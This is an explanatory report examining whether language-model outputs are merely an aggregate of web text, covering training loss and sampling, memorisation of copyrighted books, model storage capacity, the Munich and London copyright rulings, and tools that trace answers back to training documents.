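# Are the outputs of language models an aggregate of web text?

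## What the claim says and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Developers make one by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts well across a very large body of writing, most of it collected from the web. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these numbers, called parameters or weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words, according to the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

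Language models first learn from other people's writing, so many scholars and critics conclude that they can only produce a summary of that writing. On this view, which this report calls the statistical gist view, a model repeats what people commonly write, whether or not it is true. If they are right, a chatbot's answer deserves about as much trust as a well-worded opinion poll, and we shouldn't expect a model to correct a widespread mistake or discover anything new. The view is often stated as a slogan, but its careful defenders hold versions that differ from the slogan and from one another.

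### The view in its best versions

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, is the best-known statement of the claim. It begins with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The photocopier used lossy compression, which saves space by discarding some information. Its software had classed the three labels as similar, stored only one of them and printed it three times. Because the copy was sharp, the errors were harder to notice than they would have been on a smudged one.

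Chiang then imagines somebody who is about to lose the Internet for good and wants to keep all the text of the Web on a server with one per cent of the necessary space. The server can't hold the exact text, so a program stores statistical regularities instead and answers questions with "the gist". Chiang thinks ChatGPT is roughly like this program. In his view, its invented facts are compression artefacts, like the room labels, and it rewords text only because it can't quote it exactly, though the fluent rewording makes it look like a student who has understood the material.

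Chiang's essay also suggests that compression, pushed far enough, might amount to understanding, a point that people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would be to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could then do sums that were never in the file. Chiang thought models had not got that far because of how GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, did arithmetic. It nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly but got only ten per cent right with five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the 1. The argument therefore relies on how one early model did at sums. Chiang also wrote that lossy compression would no longer describe models if they began to produce text good enough to train new models on.

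A stricter, philosophical version of the view holds that a bare language model answers a different question from the one its user asks. Somebody who types "The capital of Australia is" wants to know about Australia, but the model supplies the words that tend to follow that phrase in human writing. The two answers often coincide. Still, a high probability for the word "Canberra" is a fact about text, and the model alone cannot check its words against the world. Defenders of this version usually grant that the argument does not apply in the same way to a larger system with a search engine or a camera attached.

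Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues gave the view its most developed academic form in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They compare models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses details about production into one number that buyers can act on, and they argue that a model does something similar for text. Following Chiang, they call models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, and they attribute the persistent invention of facts to models having "no conception of truth and falsity". Yet they also expect that models could reveal patterns in human culture that no single person could see, which goes beyond what the comparison with a lossy copy suggests.

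Two of the four, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, returned to the subject in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They hold that language models are "no more than coarse-grainings" of their training text, with some later processing, but "also no less". A coarse-graining is a simplified representation meant to keep what matters about something complicated. Their examples include Chiang's blurry picture and statistical approximations of economies and turbulent weather. A weather model leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere, yet it can forecast storms that nobody has yet recorded. Agreeing that a language model is a coarse-graining therefore settles little about what it can do, because that depends on what the simplification keeps.

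All these versions rest on one argument about training. Farrell and Shalizi point out that anyone who fits a statistical model to perform well on average accepts worse results in rare situations in exchange for better ones in common situations. The *Science* article likewise concludes that models should be most accurate where their training data are most plentiful, and least accurate where the data are sparse or the situation is new.

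### Four claims that usually travel together

The statistical gist view bundles at least four claims, and a person can hold one without the others.

The copying claim is that a model's outputs are stored pieces of training text, either exact or blurred. If it is true, a search of the training text should find a close match for whatever the model writes, and the model should fail on questions with no close match there. Recovering long passages word for word would support the copying claim but count against the blurred version, because Chiang expected that nobody would ever get an exact quotation out of a model.

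The majority claim is that a model gives the answer that appears most often in its training text. If so, a model should repeat a falsehood that appears there more often than the truth. It should also do worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones, and changing the proportions of the training text should change its answers correspondingly.

According to the truth claim, only a statement's frequency can lead a model to favour it when it is true. The clearest test would remove any difference in frequency by giving a model as many wrong answers as right ones to the same questions. If the claim holds, the model should favour neither.

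The last claim, the ceiling claim, is that a model cannot know or do more than the people who wrote its training text. If this were true, a model that learned only from weak chess players would play weak chess, and no model would prove a theorem that no mathematician has proved.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for all of them. For example, a model that recites a page of a novel has certainly stored the page, but that page is not the most common answer to any question. Farrell and colleagues plainly hold something like the truth claim, but their hopes for undiscovered patterns are hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling.

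### How a model learns to predict

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve German words of the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook's example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". In a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The learned distribution is the set of probabilities for all possible next tokens in a given context. To write, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

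The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Jurafsky and Martin liken it to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after each mistake. In pretraining the network does the guessing, and after each guess the training program shifts the weights a little so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. A formula called the cross-entropy loss measures how bad the guesses were. For a passage of T predictions, as Jurafsky and Martin give it, the loss is

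L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token which actually followed, and the sum runs over every position in the passage. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive. The formula has no term for truth. It does not contain the word "common" either, and frequency enters only because a frequent continuation turns up in the sum more often.

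To score well, a network has to learn more than the simplicity of the score suggests. Some arithmetic in its weights helps it predict the word after "The square root of 4 is", and it needs a fact about Virginia Woolf to finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". It has too few parameters to store the whole corpus, which would also work. Llama 3.1 405B had about 37 tokens of training text for every parameter.

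The formula lets us put numbers on the argument about average accuracy. Suppose that one kind of text makes up a tenth of the corpus and another kind makes up one part in 100,000. If the network's loss on the common kind falls by 0.01, the overall loss falls by 0.001. To bring the same benefit, the loss on the rare kind would have to fall by 100, which is normally far more than is possible. Training therefore favours common material. The argument looks strong for isolated facts, since a minor poet's birthplace has to share the network's limited capacity with everything else. It is weaker for skills. A network that has learned to carry the 1 can use the same procedure on a sum that appears on a thousand pages and on a sum that appears on none, so the rare case does not have to be learned separately. How far real models learn such procedures has to be determined by experiment, not from the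 argument about averages.

### Sixty pages for Sydney

Suppose a language model is trained on a corpus with 100 pages about the capital of Australia. On 60 of them the writer calls Sydney the capital, and on the other 40 the writer correctly names Canberra. Nothing else in the corpus indicates which city is the capital.

If the model gives "Sydney" probability q, its average loss on these pages is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log (1 − q). The loss is 0.98 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5, and 0.67 at q = 0.6, which is the minimum. A model that gave nearly all the probability to "Sydney" would have a much higher average loss because of its high loss on the 40 Canberra pages. The model minimizes its loss by frequency matching, that is, by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware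 of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) makes the same point about real models, that they are fitted to reproduce the distribution of the corpus.

So a model with only pretraining would say Sydney 60 times in 100 and Canberra 40 times, rather than always giving the most common answer. The output depends on how the program picks from the distribution, which a setting called temperature controls. The network gives each token a raw score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, they are squared to give 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69 per cent Sydney and 31 per cent Canberra. At 0.1, Sydney gets 98 per cent. Greedy decoding, which always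 takes the most likely token, gives Sydney every time.

The majority claim is therefore at least as much about how tokens are chosen from a model's probabilities as about the model itself. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a token with a 60 per cent probability is chosen every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers avoid greedy decoding for most uses because the text is generic and repetitive, but that plain sampling at temperature 1 lets in too many odd tokens, so developers often choose something in between. Any temperature below 1 pushes output towards the majority.

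Suppose 40 of the 100 pages are encyclopedia pages, 39 of which name Canberra, and the other 60 are chat and travel posts, 59 of which name Sydney. The totals have not changed, but the model can lower its loss by telling the two kinds of page apart by their style. The best prediction is now a 39 in 40 probability of Canberra if the prompt reads like the opening of an encyclopedia article, and a 59 in 60 probability of Sydney if it reads like a chatty post. A weaker cue gives probabilities in between. For example, if the prompt's wording is four times as common on the encyclopedia pages as in the posts, the encyclopedia pages get a total weight of 160 against 60 for the posts, and the probability of Canberra is about 71 per cent.

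| Prompt | Canberra at temperature 1 | Canberra at temperature 0.5 | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue to the kind of page | 40% | 31% | Sydney |
| Weak encyclopedia cue | 71% | 86% | Canberra |
| Clear encyclopedia style | 97.5% | 99.9% | Canberra |
| Clear chat style | 1.7% | 0.03% | Sydney |

All four rows come from the same 100 pages. A prediction based only on the overall count would be Sydney for every row, and wrong for half of them. Shalizi, who defends the statistical view, writes that "Prompting is conditioning". The prompt determines which part of the distribution the answer comes from. When a prompt matches nothing in the corpus, the network uses contexts that its weights treat as similar. This smoothing is why a model can respond sensibly to a sentence that nobody has written before.

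Canberra is the top answer in the encyclopedia rows because encyclopedia writers put it there, and if they had all written Melbourne, Melbourne would have been the top answer. The claim about truth holds to this extent, but the example contradicts the idea that a model has one answer per question, fixed by how often each answer appears on the web.

### A distribution, a sample and an average

People often call a model's output an average of the web, and Chiang's essay lends some support to this description. An image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging the neighbouring ones. Chiang suggests that ChatGPT similarly finds the text that lies between two points when someone asks it to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

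Averaging is a loose description of the mechanism. If 60 pages give the height of a mountain as 2,000 metres and 40 give it as 3,000, the average is 2,400, which appears on no page. A model that has learned the distribution, meaning all the possible answers and their probabilities, draws a sample from it and gives 2,000 or 3,000. Some answers, such as the names of cities, have no average at all. Chiang's photocopier was not averaging either. The mean of the three room sizes is 17.55, but the machine printed 14.13, a real value in the wrong place, which looks much more like the errors models make. Still, a model samples one token at a time, so it can combine draws into a sentence, or a falsehood, that no page contains.

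Within a week of Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised a related objection in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He points out that lossy compression is meant to recover the original picture, whereas nobody needs ChatGPT to recover the original Wikipedia article. Many possible articles on a topic would be as good as the existing one, and Fortnow treats the real article as a random pick from that set. In his account, training removes the randomness, as a juice maker removes water to make concentrate. Generation then adds fresh randomness to produce another article from the set.

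The idea can be stated precisely using K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints a text x. One can split such a description into a program p that describes a set of m texts including x, and a number that picks x out of the set, so that |p| + log m ≈ K(x). In the analogy, p is the concentrate and log m is the amount of water. Fortnow adds that no algorithm can find the ideal p in general, so real models will keep making mistakes. A commenter under the post objected that Chiang's "original picture" could just as well mean the knowledge in the corpus rather than its exact wording. That objection is fair, and Chiang's analogy holds under that reading, but it becomes much less clear what counts as blur.

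Other early critics preferred to think of a model as a simulator, a machine that can continue the text of any character a prompt sets up, including the polite assistant. This view explains why a model that had just failed a problem in its default voice could solve it when asked to answer as an algebra teacher. In terms of the Australian example, the request moves the model to a different row of the table.

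### What post-training changes

Everything so far concerns base models, which have had only pretraining. Chatbots have also had post-training, which changes the same weights by other methods. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 criticism of the phrase "just predicts the next word" published in The Argument, illustrates the difference with GPT-2, a small base model. Given a question about who was president in 1880, GPT-2 didn't name anybody but continued the sentence in the tone of a history book, with made-up details about a president who resigned under fire. A current assistant answers the same question.

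The article concludes that assistants are no longer simply next-token predictors. A reader replied underneath that they still are, since fine-tuning and hidden instructions merely shift the distribution. The reader is right about the mechanism, because an assistant still produces a probability for each token and draws from the result. The article also exaggerates the contrast, because GPT-2 is weak, and Jurafsky and Martin explain that even a base model will tend to answer a question if the prompt is laid out as a list of questions and answers. But the shift matters. Once training has moved the distribution, its probabilities are no longer estimates of how often people write something, so the frequency of a claim on the web is not enough to show how likely a chatbot is to make it.

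The size of that loss depends on the kind of post-training, and Jurafsky and Martin list three. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. In preference alignment, a person or another model chooses one of two responses to each request and rejects the other, and training makes the chosen kind more probable. Farrell and colleagues accommodate both by counting the raters among the many people whose judgment a model passes on.

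Even so, these methods can affect answers that nobody has rated. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers*, Owain Evans suggests that when a model replies without writing out any reasoning, its answer probably draws on many documents, with more weight for those that are relevant and those that resemble sources which led to truthful answers during fine-tuning. In the example of the 100 pages, suppose that trainers have rewarded accurate answers on other subjects but never on Australia, and that this makes encyclopedia pages count five times. Canberra then has 196 votes and Sydney 64, so the minority answer wins with 75 per cent. Evans offers his account as a quick and partly speculative sketch, with no new experiments, and thinks a pure voting picture is wrong because models can answer elementary mathematics questions they have never seen. But even this sketch undermines the simplest form of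 the truth claim, because a true statement can gain weight from the kind of source it appears in, however common or rare the statement itself is.

The remaining kind of post-training fits the statistical gist view least well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works through problems that have a clear right answer and is trained on whether its results are correct. In the textbook's example, Albert buys two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each, and eats all 48 slices. The reward depends on whether the model answers 48, regardless of whether any web page contains that answer or how many people would give a wrong one. Web text still matters, because the model must sometimes produce a right answer before there is anything to reward, and at the start of this stage its attempts come from what it learned from human text.

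## Books stored in model weights, and what two courts made of it

Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe a language model as a giant copying machine, and the companies tend to reply that it holds only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested both descriptions in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, using 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used to train their models. They chose half of the books at random and half by hand. The hand-picked half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta, the company behind the Llama models.

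### Measuring whether a passage is in the weights

Cooper and colleagues take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product:

P = p(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

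Because P is the product of 50 probabilities, a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 tries. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if P is at least 0.1 per cent, which takes a typical probability of about 87 per cent per token, or an average cross-entropy loss of no more than 0.14. A single run of the model over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. The researchers repeat the calculation every ten characters through the whole book, which takes about 27,000 calculations for *The Great Gatsby*.

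Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a passage is evidence that a model stored it, because prose has so many possible continuations that a model does not produce 50 exact tokens by luck. But a model can also produce text it never stored if the text is easy to predict. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that output alone does not prove memorisation, and give the example of a model that correctly answers a sum it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this problem by running their test on text that the models could not have stored. In one novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being produced, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

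So a passage above the threshold is good evidence of a stored copy, but a passage below it is much weaker evidence that there is no copy, because the model may need a longer prompt to reproduce it. When the researchers supplied 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, the share of the book they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

### One book almost complete, most books barely at all

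Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, holds nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of each book's text, counted in characters, falls within 50-token passages that the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Pythia 12B is a smaller model whose training data also included Books3.

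| Model | Book | 1% or better | 10% or better | 50% or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

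At the lowest threshold, 0.1 per cent, the figure for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is 96.3 per cent. These percentages describe short passages, each prompted with text from the real book, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract the whole novel. They gave the model the first few words of the opening chapter and then fed it only its own output, except at the ends of chapters, where it tended to stop and they had to supply the next heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The copying claim is therefore true for this book, and Chiang's comparison with a blurry JPEG did not allow for such close copying.

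In both of the large Llama models in the table, however, most of the 200 books had less than 2 per cent of their text above even the lowest threshold. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from the whole of Books3, yet it also holds a complete copy of *1984*. Each side in a lawsuit can therefore quote a correct number that supports its own description.

### Why repeated text sticks

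*Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, so being in the training data can't alone explain the difference. The most likely reason is that passages from *Harry Potter*, the more famous book, also appear in many other places, and each copy counts separately in the pretraining loss.

Famous quotations in the books provide some of the best evidence. Microsoft did not train its model Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they could extract text from only four small parts of the book. These contained widely reprinted quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The seven largest models, made by four organisations, all held the same two passages from *Beloved*. Both contain lines that many websites quote.

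Developers can also repeat text by training on the same data several times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model of about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over them.

Repetition only partly explains what a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B holds about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, hold about 4 and 6 per cent. Cooper and colleagues attribute such gaps to developers' training choices, such as whether to remove duplicates, but acknowledge that nobody fully understands why a model memorises one text and not another.

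Memorisation therefore depends heavily on how often an exact string of words appears in the training data. A thousand people who share a belief will hardly ever express it in the same 50 tokens. A model may thus store a psalm word for word without storing any sentence that states the most common opinion on the web, so memorisation provides little evidence for or against the majority claim.

### Three and a half gigabytes for sixty terabytes

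Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no rule to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Their information content is also known exactly, since each token takes log₂ V bits to write down when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. After training, the model's probabilities can be used to encode the strings it has seen in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the weights hold. As the researchers increased the number of strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at what they took to be the model's capacity.

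It came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. More precise weights hardly helped: the average was 3.51 bits when each parameter took up 16 bits on disk and 3.83 when it took up 32. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the comparison with a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens looks like this:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

15 trillion tokens × about 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

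The text is nearly 17,000 times too large for the model to store. Morris and colleagues put the corpus at around 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and so suggests compressed rather than plain text. Compressed text is arguably the fairer comparison, and on that figure the corpus is still more than 1,900 times too large. The model has one bit of storage for roughly every 520 tokens it reads.

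The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is less certain than the conclusion that a model cannot keep all its text. The models in the capacity table of Morris and colleagues have at most 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation. Other set-ups give lower figures, which would make the store smaller. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for made-up facts. For a model to keep all its text, its true capacity would have to be about two thousand times the highest of these estimates, which is far more bits than a parameter has.

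A single novel, by contrast, would take up little of a model's capacity. Suppose that a model's general knowledge of English reduces the storage needed for an average token to 2.5 bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens then takes 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about a million such novels if it stored nothing else, five times the number of books in Books3. It has plenty of space for *Sandman Slim*, but it has to use the same space for everything else it retains from the corpus.

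### What a compressor this small has to keep

Any lossy compressor needs a rule for what to throw away. Image formats drop detail that the eye is likely to miss. In a language model the rule is the training loss, which favours patterns that recur often, as a rough calculation shows. At 2.5 bits per token, a passage of 100 tokens takes 250 bits to store, and storing it saves 250 bits of loss each time the passage occurs in the corpus. A passage that occurs a thousand times therefore saves 250,000 bits for the same storage as one that occurs once. A regularity of spelling or grammar that saves only a hundredth of a bit per token but applies to a billion tokens saves ten million bits. That is forty times the saving from the repeated passage, so the regularity would be worth keeping even if it took up forty times as much room.

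A model with limited capacity should therefore keep heavily repeated passages and widely useful patterns, and lose the wording of pages that appeared only once in its training data. Morris and colleagues observed something close to this when they switched from random strings to real text. As they increased the amount of text, their models memorised particular samples until they reached capacity. After that, memorisation declined and the models began to learn reusable patterns instead. From these experiments, they predict that most current models were trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably, from the model alone, whether an average passage was in the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models generally store copies of their training text, because a stored copy of an average passage would leave a trace.

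We cannot work out from the sum which regularities a model has kept. A table of word counts would also be small, as would a set of stock phrases that the model recombines. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) lists the belief that models just memorise their training data as a misconception, but warns that focusing on verbatim copying draws attention away from uncredited paraphrase, which is more common. The tests on books detect only exact wording, so someone who believes that models copy in a blurred form could still argue that most answers paraphrase some page. Checking this requires matching outputs with training documents.

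### Song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025 a German court ruled on whether model weights can contain a copy in the legal sense. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI argued that the models store no specific texts and only reflect patterns from the data as a whole. But ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics almost unchanged when simply asked for the words of a named song, with invented lines mostly at the beginning or end.

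The judges compared the lyrics with the outputs and, according to PwC's *LG München*, ruled out a chance match because the texts were too long and complex. Cooper and colleagues reason in the same way, though the court did not use their probabilities or their tests on unseen books. Many websites also repeat the lyrics of hit songs. The headnotes to the judgment of LG München I (2025), the regional court, state that memorisation in a model is a reproduction under German copyright law, and that nobody has to find a separate data record for the work. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that German law lets companies make copies while assembling data for text and data mining, but that the court did not extend this exception to memorisation in the model.

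OpenAI's description of its models and the court's finding can both be true. A model learns only probabilities, but if those probabilities make each next word of a song nearly certain, they fix the song as firmly as a file would, and a computer can use them to reproduce it.

### Photographs in London

A week earlier, an English judge had apparently reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image model. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the claim that the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. In the sentence that drew most attention, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

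The judge had little opportunity to find otherwise, because Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the parties agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images. Getty had also dropped its main claims during the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty could not show that any training had taken place in Britain, and that it dropped its complaint about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block certain prompts. The remaining question was whether, under the statute, a model that does not contain a copy can still be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge held that it cannot.

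The court did hear one piece of technical evidence similar to the calculation for the 8-billion-parameter model. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a commentary that welcomes the ruling, quotes an expert who compared a dataset of about 220 terabytes with weights of 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one. This is a sound argument that the weights can't hold most of the images, but it doesn't show that they hold none, since Llama 3.1 70B is also tiny compared with its training text and contains a complete novel. The judge accepted that models can memorise some works, and noted that there was no evidence that the model had been over-exposed to any Getty image.

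The two rulings therefore conflict less on the facts than they seem to. The Munich judges saw the model reproduce nine specific texts. In the London case, nobody claimed that a particular photograph was in the weights, so that judgment is poor evidence about what weights can contain.

### Later rulings and appeals

The Munich court returned to the question on 31 July 2026, when it largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the judges again found memorisation. Suno's system cuts recordings into segments of a few hundredths of a second and deliberately discards detail. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court held that this made no difference and compared the model with MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail but are still copies. The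 Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) calls the judgment a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The wording of the two judgments supports that reading, but it overlooks what Getty had conceded.

OpenAI has appealed the ruling on song lyrics, and the case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026) reported OpenAI's view that the judges had misunderstood how models work, because models store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve. The higher court will therefore have to address the copying claim directly.

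The English appeal probably will not decide what is in the weights. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* describes the dispute as one about the wording of the statute, and Getty still does not need to prove that Stable Diffusion contains its pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* dates the Court of Appeal hearing to November 2026. In the same month, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright. That opinion does not bind the judges, and it concerns what a chatbot shows its users, which a court can examine without deciding that question.

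## Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers who have a model's training text can look for a page that an ordinary answer might paraphrase. They can search the text for the answer's words or estimate which documents made the model more likely to give that answer. Both methods are easier to judge after seeing what a program can do using only counts of other people's text.

### A program that only counts

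Before neural networks became standard, most language models were n-gram models, which predict by counting. A 5-gram model takes the last four tokens of a prompt, finds every place in its corpus where those four occur in a row, and gives each possible next token a probability equal to the fraction of those places where it comes next. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit of four by using the longest sequence of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus.

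Take the prompt "My dentist wrongly insists that the capital of Australia is", and treat each word as one token. The program searches for the whole prompt and finds nothing, so it drops "My", then "dentist", and so on. Suppose that it first succeeds with "that the capital of Australia is", which occurs five times, four times before "Canberra" and once before "Sydney". Then

P(Canberra) = count("that the capital of Australia is Canberra") / count("that the capital of Australia is") = 4/5

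The program ignores the many more pages that contain only the shorter phrase "the capital of Australia is". It also ignores the word "wrongly", which would lead a human reader to guess that the dentist says Sydney.

To count phrases quickly, Liu and colleagues sort every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase then lie side by side, so the program only has to find the first and last. They built such indexes for four collections totaling 5 trillion tokens, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

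They measured accuracy with a smaller corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. On new human writing, the program gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, this rose above 75 per cent.

Although the program has no grammar and no training beyond counting, it is good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as the end of "Trinity College". It is poor at recalling facts, probably because the text it matches leaves out too much of the context. The median match was only six tokens long. Given a sum that isn't in the corpus, it could match only the last few symbols and return whatever usually follows them.

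When Liu and colleagues mixed the program's predictions with those of neural models as large as Llama 2 70B, the mixture predicted text better than the neural model alone. The program's counts therefore added information that the neural models had not already stored.

### Rules chosen after the fact

A model might still follow simple counting rules most of the time. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this with rules that use up to seven tokens of context and keep, drop or blank out each one. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, while another counts what follows "the" followed by any word and then "dog". With seven tokens there are 378 distinct rules.

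Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories. For each token in 100 unseen stories, he looked for the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. The rule and the model had the same most likely token 78 or 79 per cent of the time, depending on how he measured closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent.

Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the small model's prediction, so the result does not show that the model is four-fifths a table of counts. A single fixed procedure, which always used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 56.7 per cent of the time. The other 21 points or so come from picking the right rule out of hundreds, and the counts do not determine which rule that will be. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. He also doubts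 that rules about literal tokens could account for a model that writes a thirty-line rhyming poem on request.

The result gives the majority claim some support, since the model often returns the most common continuation of some version of the context. It gives less support to the idea that these networks are best at counting. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, learn arbitrary tables of n-gram probabilities less well than plain counting does.

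### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can check the models' answers against the text they were trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) adapted the infini-gram index for this purpose. For OLMo 2 32B, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

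OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of an answer that fall within a single sentence and occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, preferring long stretches with unusual words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of typical length takes about four and a half seconds.

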